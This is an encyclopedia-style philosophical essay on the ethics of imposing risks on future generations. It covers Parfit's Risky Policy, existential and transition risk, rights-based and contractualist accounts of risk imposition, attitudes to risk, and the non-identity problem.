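# The ethics of imposing risks on future generations

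## What does it mean to impose a risk on people who are not yet born?

People alive today can endanger later people. They bury waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years, warm the climate, keep nuclear weapons, and build technologies whose effects nobody has seen before. The ethics of imposing risks on future generations is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when such acts are permissible, given that the people affected have no say in the choice and, in the worst outcomes, would never exist. It draws on economics, the general theory of risk, and population ethics, which is the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

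A standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. One, which Parfit calls the Risky Policy, would give the community a somewhat higher standard of living over the next hundred years. It involves burying nuclear waste where there is no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries, but the waste stays radioactive for thousands of years, and the ground can shift in that time. The community chooses the Risky Policy. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They feel no effects until it kills them at about the age of 40. Their lives, though short, are worth living.

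Parfit designed the case to illustrate the non-identity problem. The choice of policy also affects which people come into existence, so the victims would never have lived under the safe alternative. The case is also useful apart from this puzzle, because those who gain from the policy die long before anyone suffers from it, and the earthquake is only a possibility when the policy is chosen.

In everyday speech, a *risk* is a possibility that something bad will happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly. Sven Ove Hansson lists five technical senses in *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). An engineer might use "the risk" to mean a release of radiation, the buried waste that causes it, or its probability. Since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, many analysts have used the word to mean the expected loss, which is the probability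 of an event multiplied by its severity. If an earthquake had a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would kill 5,000 people, the risk would be 50 deaths. Much of the philosophical writing keeps to the everyday sense. There is good reason to do so here, because a figure of 50 expected deaths doesn't show who is in danger or who put them in danger.

Decision theorists call a choice a decision under *risk* when the chooser knows the relevant probabilities, as with fair dice, and a decision under *uncertainty* when the chooser knows only some of them, or none. Hansson points out that, strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification, though often a helpful one. It is more helpful when there is a good record to draw on. Engineers can take the failure rate of a familiar component from long experience, but for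 a new type they rely on expert estimates. Estimates for the buried waste are closer to guesswork. Geologists have evidence about past earthquakes, but nobody has observed a waste store for five thousand years. There may be no record at all for a technology that nobody has built yet.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) adopts a definition on which imposing a risk means making it more likely that something bad will happen to somebody else. The harm need not occur. In one of the stock examples the paper discusses, a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. Nothing happens when he pulls the trigger, and the friend never finds out. Judith Thomson calls cases like this "pure risks". They cause no injury, yet most people would think the man had wronged his friend. The community in Parfit's story also imposes the risk on the day it buries the waste, and would have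 done so even if the ground had never moved. Imposing a risk doesn't require a target either. Hansson compares throwing a brick down at a person with throwing a brick off a high building without checking who is below. Someone who fails to check has no victim in mind, and neither does the community.

*Future generations* are the people who will live later and do not exist now. They include a child born next year and a person born in the year 7000, but not today's infants, whom political speeches often include. The fact that these people do not exist yet is a poor excuse for endangering them. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the child would not have been hurt, and this is true even though the child was not yet born when he left it there.

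Other differences between future people and contemporaries matter more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the living have permanent, one-way power over those who come later, while power among contemporaries is fairly fluid. The living can use up what their successors will need, and remote successors cannot trade with them or retaliate. The living also help determine whether future people will exist, how many there will be, and who they will be.

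### Three contrasts

Arguments about these dangers often fail to distinguish three questions: whether a risk falls on the person who takes it or on others, whether it threatens some people or everyone, and whether anyone could repair the harm.

A mountaineer who climbs without a rope takes a risk for herself. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes societal risks that individuals largely choose, such as eating saturated fat, from those that mostly come to people without their choosing, such as liquefied natural gas facilities. Hansson adds an intermediate case, in which one person imposes a risk and the other accepts it, as a patient accepts the risks of surgery. This intermediate case cannot arise across centuries because, as Parfit observes, the community cannot communicate with people who will live many centuries later, and so cannot ask for their consent.

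Some people take risks with humanity's future, and other people live with the results. Talk of humanity "gambling with its own future" hides this by treating humanity as one long-lived person who does both. The Risky Policy is an extreme case, because the people who choose it bear none of the danger. Nuclear war is a mixed case, because the people who start it could die along with everyone else, but they would still be imposing a risk on others.

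A risk of killing some people differs from a risk of killing everyone, even when each person's chance of dying is the same. Suppose that each of eight billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year from some new cause. If the deaths are independent of one another, as most road deaths are, about eight million people will die and the rest will survive. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together. Each person's chance of dying and the expected number of deaths are unchanged, so neither figure distinguishes the two cases. But in the second case, by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and the only other possible outcome is human extinction. In Parfit's story, thousands die, but other people remain who can care for the sick and learn from the mistake.

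In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) explores the idea that some risks are wrong to impose because the resulting harm could not be repaired. In one form of this idea, it is wrong to risk a harm that is irreparable in principle, meaning the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing. In the other, it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable in principle but too large for people to realistically repair. Whether a loss can be repaired may depend on whose loss one considers. The victims of the Risky Policy cannot get their lives back, but their community may recover. A poisoned river may run clear again after fifty years, but the extinction of a species is permanent, and is presumably the sort of loss that the first form is meant to cover.

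These contrasts are independent of one another. The climber's fatal fall is irreversible but affects only her, whereas a worldwide recession affects nearly everyone, and economies recover from it. Human extinction would be irreversible and would affect everyone, including people who had no part in causing it, which is probably why people so easily confuse the contrasts when discussing it.

### Worse lives, or none

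Most familiar dangers to posterity would make future people's circumstances worse without preventing there from being future people. The Risky Policy does this by cutting lives short. In another case from the same chapter, *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit describes a community that depletes certain resources. Compared with what conservation would have produced, the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower for many centuries. On most expectations, climate change is a similar danger, because there will still be people, but they will live in a hotter and harder world.

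Unlike pollution or resource depletion, extinction leaves no later people to be harmed by what their ancestors did. The people killed in the catastrophe suffer a familiar kind of loss on an enormous scale. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of all the generations that would have followed makes the outcome even worse.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of what humanity could become. The second part follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), which includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. An irreversible collapse of civilisation would count, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny. In both cases there would still be future people, living much worse lives than they might have,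 so existential risks include risks of worse future lives as well as risks of no future lives. A plague that killed half of humanity would be horrifying but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. Thorstad models every existential risk as a risk of extinction, partly to keep the mathematics manageable, and notes that many of the estimates he examines do the same.

The question became pressing after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave people their first conceivable means of ending human life. Earlier threats to the whole species, such as asteroids, had come from nature, and no generation had chosen them. Civil nuclear power later produced waste that will outlast any existing government.

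### How risk builds up over time

An earthquake that does not come this century may come in the next, so a single probability is rarely enough to describe a long-lasting danger. The *hazard rate*, which Thorstad calls "period risk", is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, given that none has happened before. If the hazard rate is 10 per cent per century, the chance as of today that the catastrophe comes in the second century is 9 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance that it will already have come in the first. For people who have safely reached the second century, the chance is 10 per cent.

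*Cumulative risk* is the risk added up over all periods. Over a short run, plain addition comes close to the chance of at least one catastrophe: at a hazard rate of 1 per cent per century, ten centuries add up to 10 per cent, and the exact figure is 9.6. Over a long run addition overshoots, since a hundred such centuries add up to 100 per cent and yet survival is still possible. The exact method is to multiply the chances of survival. With a constant hazard rate *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* periods is

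1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

At a risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand is about 1 in 23,000. If the hazard rates of successive periods add up without limit, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. This is the reason for thinking of all generations as sharing a limited risk budget.

Thorstad warns against reasoning from cumulative risk alone. People alive today may be able to lower the hazard rate in their own century and perhaps in nearby ones, but they have much less influence over the rate a thousand centuries from now. A seemingly modest fall in cumulative risk can therefore require very large reductions in the hazard rate of many centuries, most of which people today can do little to influence.

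The hazard rate also doesn't show why the danger exists, and the cause affects what people can do about it. A *state risk* lasts as long as humanity stays in a certain condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example that, without efforts at deflection, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk that humans created. If it carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per decade, the chance would be about 2 per cent over twenty years and nearly 10 per cent over a century.

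A *transition risk*, or step risk, is one that humanity runs once, in passing from one condition to another. For example, building some new technology for the first time might carry a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Once the technology has been built without catastrophe, that risk is over. In the simplest case, the risk is 5 per cent whether the work takes two years or twenty. Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the forum's page gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

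There is always some reason to leave a dangerous state sooner, because each further year adds to the total risk. For a transition, there is no general presumption in favor of speed or delay. Moving faster may raise the risk if it means fewer checks, and waiting may lower it if people use the time to learn. One invention can bring both kinds of risk. The first nuclear explosion posed a transition risk, and the nuclear arsenals kept since then have posed a continuing one.

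## Why is a risk imposed on others harder to justify than a risk one takes oneself?

Someone who risks her own life to make a fortune may be foolish, but both the danger and the possible gain are hers. If she risks a stranger's life for the same fortune, she keeps the money while the stranger bears the danger. Most people see a large moral difference between the two acts, even when the odds and the amount of money are the same. Philosophers have found it hard to turn this judgement into a principle, because nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk.

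### A right against every risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates the victim's rights. Suppose everyone has a right not to be killed by others. If the right covers every chance of death, nobody may drive through a town, because each trip slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. But if it covers only actual killing, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has violated nobody's rights.

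This problem is hard to solve by ignoring chances of harm below some threshold, such as one in a million. Nozick objected that the tradition of rights he was discussing has no such minimum for harms. In that tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, just as stealing a fortune does. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, grants that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but thinks the difficulty remains because the idea of a right does not determine where to set the threshold. A limit on each act also does not limit the total risk. A thousand people who each stay just below the one-in-a-million threshold could together expose the same person to a chance of harm of nearly one in a thousand.

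Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers another way to keep the right, which is to let people infringe it as long as they compensate those they put at risk. This fits a driver who hits someone, but it is less convincing for one who safely passes thousands of pedestrians and would apparently owe something to each of them.

Utilitarians avoid paralysis by dropping the right and choosing whatever has the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected value doesn't depend on who is in danger, so, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out, a utilitarian sees no moral difference between endangering oneself and endangering someone else for the same gain. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman,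 who will then have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so minimising them means sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put almost all the danger on one man. If the repairman volunteered, much of the unfairness would disappear, though the expected deaths would be the same.

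The usual defence of minimising expected deaths is that it works over many cases. If a seat-belt law cuts the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, then about a hundred people a year will live who would otherwise have died. This defence fails for rare events. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people with a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills one. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody choosing between them knows which choice will lead to fewer actual deaths. Putting many such decisions under one rule helps, because good and bad luck then tend to balance. Hansson thinks there is an absolute limit to this, and that a nuclear war would not average out even if every human decision followed the rule. Expected value may still be the right guide to extinction risks, but the most popular argument for using it doesn't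 apply to them.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, unless something overrides it. A greater benefit to just anyone is not enough to override it, since a factory's owners could then endanger its neighbours purely for their own profit. Requiring a greater benefit to the endangered person herself is too strict, because it would rule out strangers' driving, which puts her at risk and does nothing for her. But she does benefit if everyone, including her, may drive, so Hansson allows people to exchange equal risks.

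This covers cars but not factories. Suppose a factory slightly endangers a woman's health by making a product that she never uses but a man buys. A distant factory endangers him by making a product that she uses. Each bears a risk that benefits the other, though the risks differ. To cover such exchanges, Hansson allows any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But a society could meet this condition while reserving all its dangerous jobs for a lower class whose members live only marginally better than they would outside society. The final version therefore also requires the system to be equitable.

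Cost-benefit analysis requires an official to show that the total benefits exceed the total risks, whereas Hansson's rule requires the official to explain why it is acceptable to expose Ms Smith in particular. A climber who goes without a rope and endangers only herself owes nobody such an explanation, which is a large part of why imposed risks need more justification.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and much depends on how one defines "equitable". The rule also takes the right as given, so a sceptic can still ask what is wrong with a risk that never turns into harm.

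### Lost options

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks risks imposed on others matter because they reduce people's autonomy, their ability to choose among a range of worthwhile options. He defends this idea in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) and develops it in the book *Imposing Risk* (2017). He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, whether or not anyone steps in it or knows it is there. A drunk driver likewise makes some of nearby people's options unsafe, even if they never notice the car. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk has this effect, since a trap in a remote forest does not reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city.

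Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book in 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, doubts that people object to risks because they lose options. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any moment. None of her choices has become more dangerous than any other, but she has still suffered a serious wrong, and the obvious reason is that she might die. Extinction risks look more like the sponge than the trap. If a catastrophe would kill people wherever they were and whatever they were doing, the danger is hard to describe as a loss of particular options. Oberdiek counts ways of being, as well as things to do, among the options that matter, so he could perhaps say that the patient has lost the option of being safe. But then the appeal to autonomy adds little to the fact that she is in danger.

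The account of autonomy explains why a risk needs justifying, but Oberdiek uses a separate test to decide which risks are justified. Under this test, a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it, given the activity's benefits and burdens for each person. One objection is that the Amish, who reject modern transport, could veto the motor car. Oberdiek replies that one should consider all activities with the same risk profile, and that even the Amish take part in and benefit from some of these. Simons finds the reply promising but suspects that it reintroduces the adding of benefits across people, which Oberdiek criticises elsewhere.

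### Justifying a risk to each person

Oberdiek's test belongs to contractualism, the theory that an act is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. In the version T. M. Scanlon made prominent, one compares individual people's complaints rather than adding them together. So one should save Ann from a fatal illness rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

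Complaints against imposing a risk can be judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by what happens to people afterwards. Johann Frick defended the ex ante approach in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). Rüger sets out Frick's main example and then argues against him in "On Ex Ante Contractualism" (2018).

Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child an independent 0.1 per cent chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If doctors choose the risky vaccine, about a thousand children will die. Judged ex post, or by its outcome, this choice is wrong because a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

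Frick disagrees, and asks what the doctors should do if Ann were their only patient. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to her, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8, and the risky one has an expected value of 9.99. Doctors who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can tell each of them, including those who will die, that they did what was in that child's interest. Frick does not extend this argument to a third vaccine, which would cure 999,000 children and certainly fail a thousand whom the doctors can already identify. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the doctors have no comparable justification to offer the thousand. Scanlon originally favoured the ex post approach but has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

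A policy might expose each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death and save each of them an hour of travelling. Someone with another 40 years to live has about 21 million minutes left. The risk therefore shortens her expected life by 21 minutes, while the policy saves her 60. If minutes are a fair measure, the policy is in her interest, and in everyone else's too, so the ex ante approach permits it. But the expected number of deaths is one, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. Ex post, a person who dies has lost 40 years so that others could each save an hour. Since contractualists don't add up the hours saved by different people, the policy looks impermissible.

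Both verdicts have uncomfortable implications. The ex ante verdict stays the same even if the policy covers eight billion people and the expected number of deaths is 8,000. The ex post verdict depends heavily on how many people the policy covers. The chance of a death is one in a million if it covers one person, but a death is practically certain if it covers eight billion, so an offer that would be fine for one person becomes wrong when enough people receive it. Aaron James describes the general dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists allow ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from the cost-benefit analysis they set out to replace.

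Rüger attacks the ex ante approach with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. The villain will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring their occupants and reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists should protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each one's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view it is right to let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change anything, and recommends a suitably amended ex post approach.

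Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a compromise that discounts a complaint by the objective chance of harm, but not by anyone's ignorance. Zeta's complaint would presumably keep its full strength, because she is already in the ordinary box. But the compromise requires objective chances to exist, and Rüger doubts that any do at the physical level.

Philosophers dispute whether a victim's complaint is weaker when nobody can identify the victim in advance, and the answer matters for future generations. Nobody can name the people whom a leak of buried waste will kill in the year 5000. If that ignorance weakened their complaints, they would always count for less than known victims, simply because they live far in the future.

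### Choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown

The comparison of 21 minutes with 60 used expected value, but some people would still refuse the trade. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that such caution can be rational. Her example is a choice between a dull, secure job, worth 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failure (worth 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (worth 4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (worth 6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (worth 7).

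Buchak splits the gamble into steps. The worker is sure of at least 1 and has an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of a further 2, and a 1 per cent chance of the last 1. Someone who maximises expected value weights each step by its probability. A cautious person may give the less likely gains less weight than that, for example by squaring the probabilities.

| Gain | Chance of getting it | Value with ordinary weights | Value with squared weights |
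|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Next 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| Next 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Last 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 4.01 | 3.1001 |

The first worker narrowly prefers the start-up and the second clearly prefers the secure job, although they assign the same values and probabilities to the outcomes. They differ only in risk aversion, which here means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Buchak considers both workers rational.

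Buchak imagines having to choose a treatment for an acquaintance without knowing his attitude to risk. He has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give mild relief to a pulled muscle. People may reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks one ought to choose ice for the acquaintance. She thinks that in general one should use a person's own attitude to risk if one knows it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In the start-up case, if squaring the probabilities were the most cautious reasonable attitude, one should keep a stranger in the secure job.

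Buchak contrasts taking a gamble for a stranger with buying them an ice cream. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a good reason to buy the stranger chocolate. But if most people would take a particular gamble and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks one should not take it for the stranger, because a person who ends up badly off needs a stronger justification than a person who ends up well off. For example, it sounds irresponsible to justify the gamble to someone in intense pain by saying "It might have been a spasm."

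Under this principle, a stranger who would gladly have taken the chance loses it. *Taking risks on behalf of another* lists two alternatives: that one may use any rational attitude to risk, or that one must defer to the attitudes of the people concerned. Buchak also derives a theory of fair distribution from her principle, by asking how people would choose if they didn't know which member of society they would be. Weithman (2025) criticises this derivation in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, but one can reject the derivation and still accept the advice about the sore shoulder.

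### Eight billion separate risks, or one shared risk

If eight billion people each run an independent 1 per cent risk of death, about 80 million will die, and the actual number will almost certainly be within 30,000 of that. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies together, the expected number of deaths is also 80 million and each person's risk is still 1 per cent, so we cannot tell from these figures which case is worse.

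Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that two natural attitudes conflict. Risk equity is a preference for balancing risks across individuals, and catastrophe aversion is a special dislike of outcomes in which many people die at once. Suppose that in one option, one person dies for certain and another is safe. In a second option, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of death, so there is a 25 per cent chance that nobody dies, 50 per cent that one person does, and 25 per cent that both do. Expected deaths are 1 in both options. Anyone who cares about equity prefers the second option, while someone averse to catastrophe prefers the first because it rules out two deaths. If those who prefer the second option rank options only by how many people die, they must regard the second death as adding less badness than the first. Keeney's general result is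 that anyone who favours equity and ranks options this way must be "risk prone", or willing to gamble over the number of deaths.

Applied to the eight billion people, Keeney's risk-prone ranking favours a shared 1 per cent chance of extinction over a near-certain 80 million deaths. Fairness is an odd reason for this preference, because everyone faces the same 1 per cent risk in both cases. The oddity arises because the ranking is based only on the number of deaths. In the two-person case, the equity objection was to singling out one person, which the number of deaths doesn't show.

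In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to choose between the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people and an independent risk of 1 in N for each of them. The majority showed aversion to catastrophe, at least for this kind of choice. Their answers are evidence about attitudes but don't prove that the attitudes are correct.

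Contractualists have trouble explaining the aversion to shared risk. Ex ante, everyone's complaint is the same in both cases, and ex post the independent risks may even look worse, since somebody is certain to die, whereas the shared risk has a 99 per cent chance of leaving nobody with a complaint. Buchak's squared weights can capture the aversion, but only if applied to the total number of survivors. Independent risks leave a practically certain 7.92 billion, while the shared risk offers a 99 per cent chance of eight billion, which the squared weight makes worth about as much as a certain 7.84 billion. If the weights are applied to each person's own prospects first, the difference disappears. A chooser who respects every individual's caution therefore has no reason to prefer the independent risks unless she is also cautious about what happens to the group as a whole.

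### When the people exposed are not yet born

Hansson's exchange of equal risks does not work across long stretches of time. Drivers endanger one another, but people in the year 3000 cannot endanger anyone alive today. His wider rule requires only a system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, which can exist without a direct exchange. Later people inherit medicines and machines that earlier people took risks to develop. Oberdiek's reply about the Amish could also apply to later people, since someone who gains nothing from a particular risk may still benefit from living after generations that took risks of that kind.

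Appealing to the benefits later people will receive is a reasonable defence of the ordinary hazards of science and industry, but a poor defence of Parfit's Risky Policy, whose benefits end long before the danger does. When the risk is extinction, later people will enjoy the benefits only if the catastrophe does not happen.

Compensation is more likely to reach future generations, because money and institutions can outlive the people who set them up. It is also important among contemporaries. Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that banning highly beneficial but risky activities is often indefensible, and that requiring compensation for the resulting harms helps make an acceptable compromise. He thinks ex ante contractualists cannot explain this duty. If a policy was in everyone's interest beforehand, it is hard to see why policy-makers would owe anything to the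 person it harms.

The community that buries the waste could pay into a fund for anyone injured by a leak. The fund would have to survive for thousands of years, and its founders would have to guess what the victims will need. In Parfit's story the disease is incurable, so no payment could give back the lost decades. Making future generations richer would not compensate the few thousand people who fall ill, since they would inherit only an ordinary share of the wealth. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm proposes that people should not risk harms beyond realistic repair. This proposal is useful here because decision-makers are unsure about morality as well as the facts, and they may be able to tell that a loss would be beyond repair long before they can estimate its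 probability.

Fair distribution is the reason that applies best across generations, because it does not require trade or payment between them. Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) deals with projects such as power plants, where often a small group bears the risk and a different group receives the benefit. We can make the same comparison between people who live at different times, and the Risky Policy does badly on it. Later generations may be much richer, but higher average incomes do not make up for dying at 40, which is a grave loss in a rich society too. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to ask poorer people today to give up a great deal to protect richer people in the future.

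Buchak's advice also seems to apply to future generations, since nobody can find out how people in distant centuries will feel about risk. If one should be cautious for a stranger with a sore shoulder, there is at least as much reason to be cautious for them. But she recommends caution only "within reason", and would apply heat if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely. Caution can also favor change, because a generation that refused every new technology might leave its successors exposed to diseases and famines the technology would have prevented.

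## Can a gamble wrong people whose existence depends on it?

The case for caution on behalf of later people assumes that a risk can be bad for them. If buried waste leaks and kills a woman at 40, she seems to have the same complaint as the victim of a reckless driver. The non-identity problem casts doubt on this, because she would never have lived if the community had not buried the waste.

### The argument, premise by premise

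Applied to Parfit's Risky Policy, the argument runs as follows.

1. The choice of energy policy affects which people meet and when they conceive children, so after a few centuries it determines who is alive.
2. The people whom the leak kills would therefore never have existed under the safe policy.
3. Their lives are worth living, even though they end at about 40.
4. An act harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
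5. So choosing the Risky Policy harms none of its victims.
6. An act is wrong only if it harms someone.
7. So the community did nothing wrong by endangering these people.

Parfit supports the first premise by assuming that a person's identity depends at least partly on the egg and sperm she grew from. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change when many children are conceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, the European student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million births. Most of these people would probably not exist if neither parent had taken part. An energy policy affects jobs, prices and where people live, and over several centuries it would presumably affect who is born at least as much.

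The premise is less secure for small acts. *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations* (Davidson 2008) discusses Alan Carter's argument that one person's pollution changes the identities of some later people and worsens conditions for others, and that the two groups mostly don't overlap. If so, many of the victims would have existed anyway and could complain. Ernest Partridge replies that even a tiny change eventually alters the identities of all later people. Even if Carter is right, his argument doesn't give the victims of the Risky Policy a complaint, because a whole community chose that policy together.

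The argument also works before anyone knows whether the ground will move. Under the safe policy, this woman would never have existed, so that policy would not have given her a lower chance of dying at 40.

The sixth premise applies a person-affecting view to acts. On such a view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A few philosophers accept the argument's conclusion. David Heyd, for example, thinks that choices about who will exist can be morally criticized only for their effects on people who would exist either way. Most philosophers instead try to find a false premise.

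### Comparing outcomes rather than people

Parfit rejects the sixth premise, partly because of a case in which officials can fund only one of two medical programmes. Both address a rare condition in mothers that handicaps their children. One would test pregnant women and treat the fetus. The other would test women before they conceive and advise carriers to wait at least two months while a harmless treatment clears the condition. Both would prevent the same number of handicaps. If officials cancel the pregnancy tests, some children will have a handicap they could have lived without. If they cancel the earlier tests, none of the handicapped children will be worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed. Parfit thinks the two cancellations are equally bad, and calls this the No-Difference View.

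This judgement fits an impersonal view, on which one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for no one. Suppose 5,000 people die at 40 under the Risky Policy, while under the safe policy 5,000 different people would have lived to 80 in their place. Nobody has lost 40 years, but the first outcome contains 200,000 fewer years of life. On the impersonal view, that counts against the Risky Policy as heavily as if the same people had lost those years.

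The comparison is simple when both outcomes contain the same number of people. When the numbers differ, adding up everyone's well-being leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. In a paper published after his death, Parfit tried to base the comparison on what is good for people. Under his Wide Person-Affecting Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. He thought that existing can be good for someone even though it is not better for her than never existing, so the 5,000 shorter lives still count as benefits, but smaller ones than longer lives would have been.

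Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, raises a different worry about priority. People usually give special weight to what they owe to one another. If a government owes its coal miners protection, but its reasons to protect later generations don't rest on a duty owed to anyone, it seems entitled to put the miners' jobs first. Parfit could reply that an impersonal reason can be just as strong, as the No-Difference View implies. But Kumar wants an account on which the community has wronged its victims as well as produced a worse outcome.

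### Rights that cost their holders nothing

A gamble might wrong people whose existence depends on it if wronging someone doesn't require making them worse off. James Woodward imagines an airline that refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him. Woodward argues that people alive now can likewise violate the rights of later people without making them worse off.

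Davidson objects that the airline could have sold Smith the ticket, whereas nobody could have given the victims of the Risky Policy a life free of the disease, because they would not have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy. He doubts that anyone can violate a right that is logically impossible to respect. One reply is that people have similar duties about promises. Someone who knows she cannot keep a promise ought not to make it, and if she does, being unable to keep it is no defence. Perhaps people also ought not to create a right-holder whose right is certain to go unfulfilled. This is easier to accept when parents knowingly conceive a particular child than when a community creates a small chance of a leak centuries later.

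Parfit also objected that the victims would waive the right. Someone who is glad to be alive, and who could only have existed under these conditions, may see nothing to complain about. But being glad of the result doesn't always excuse the act. Smith, for example, may be very glad that he missed the flight and still resent the airline.

Other philosophers keep the link between wrong and harm but reject the fourth premise. On a threshold account, bringing someone into existence below some minimum level of well-being can harm her, with no need to compare her life with nonexistence. The Risky Policy harms its victims if the minimum includes a normal lifespan, but not if it requires only a life worth living. A threshold alone cannot account for every harm, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a thief who steals a rich man's convertible and clearly harms him, though he remains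 far above any plausible minimum. One remedy is to count an act as harmful if it either causes someone to be below the threshold or makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

### Acting before anyone has solved the puzzle

Davidson concedes that the non-identity problem has no satisfactory solution yet, but observes that hardly anyone has stopped believing in duties to future people. He thinks one cannot fully trust either theory or considered judgement while they conflict, and he asks what governments should do in the meantime.

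Davidson proposes treating climate damage as a wrongful harm until somebody resolves the conflict. The law already requires people who endanger others to take reasonable care, which roughly means taking precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. The Mexican government may not give less weight to harm from pollution that drifts into the United States because Americans are far away and richer. Economists who discount future damage do something close to this. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a dollar of consumption today counts as much as preventing about fifty dollars of damage a century from now. Davidson thinks that because the rules on reasonable care already exist, those who would exclude later people from them must justify doing so.

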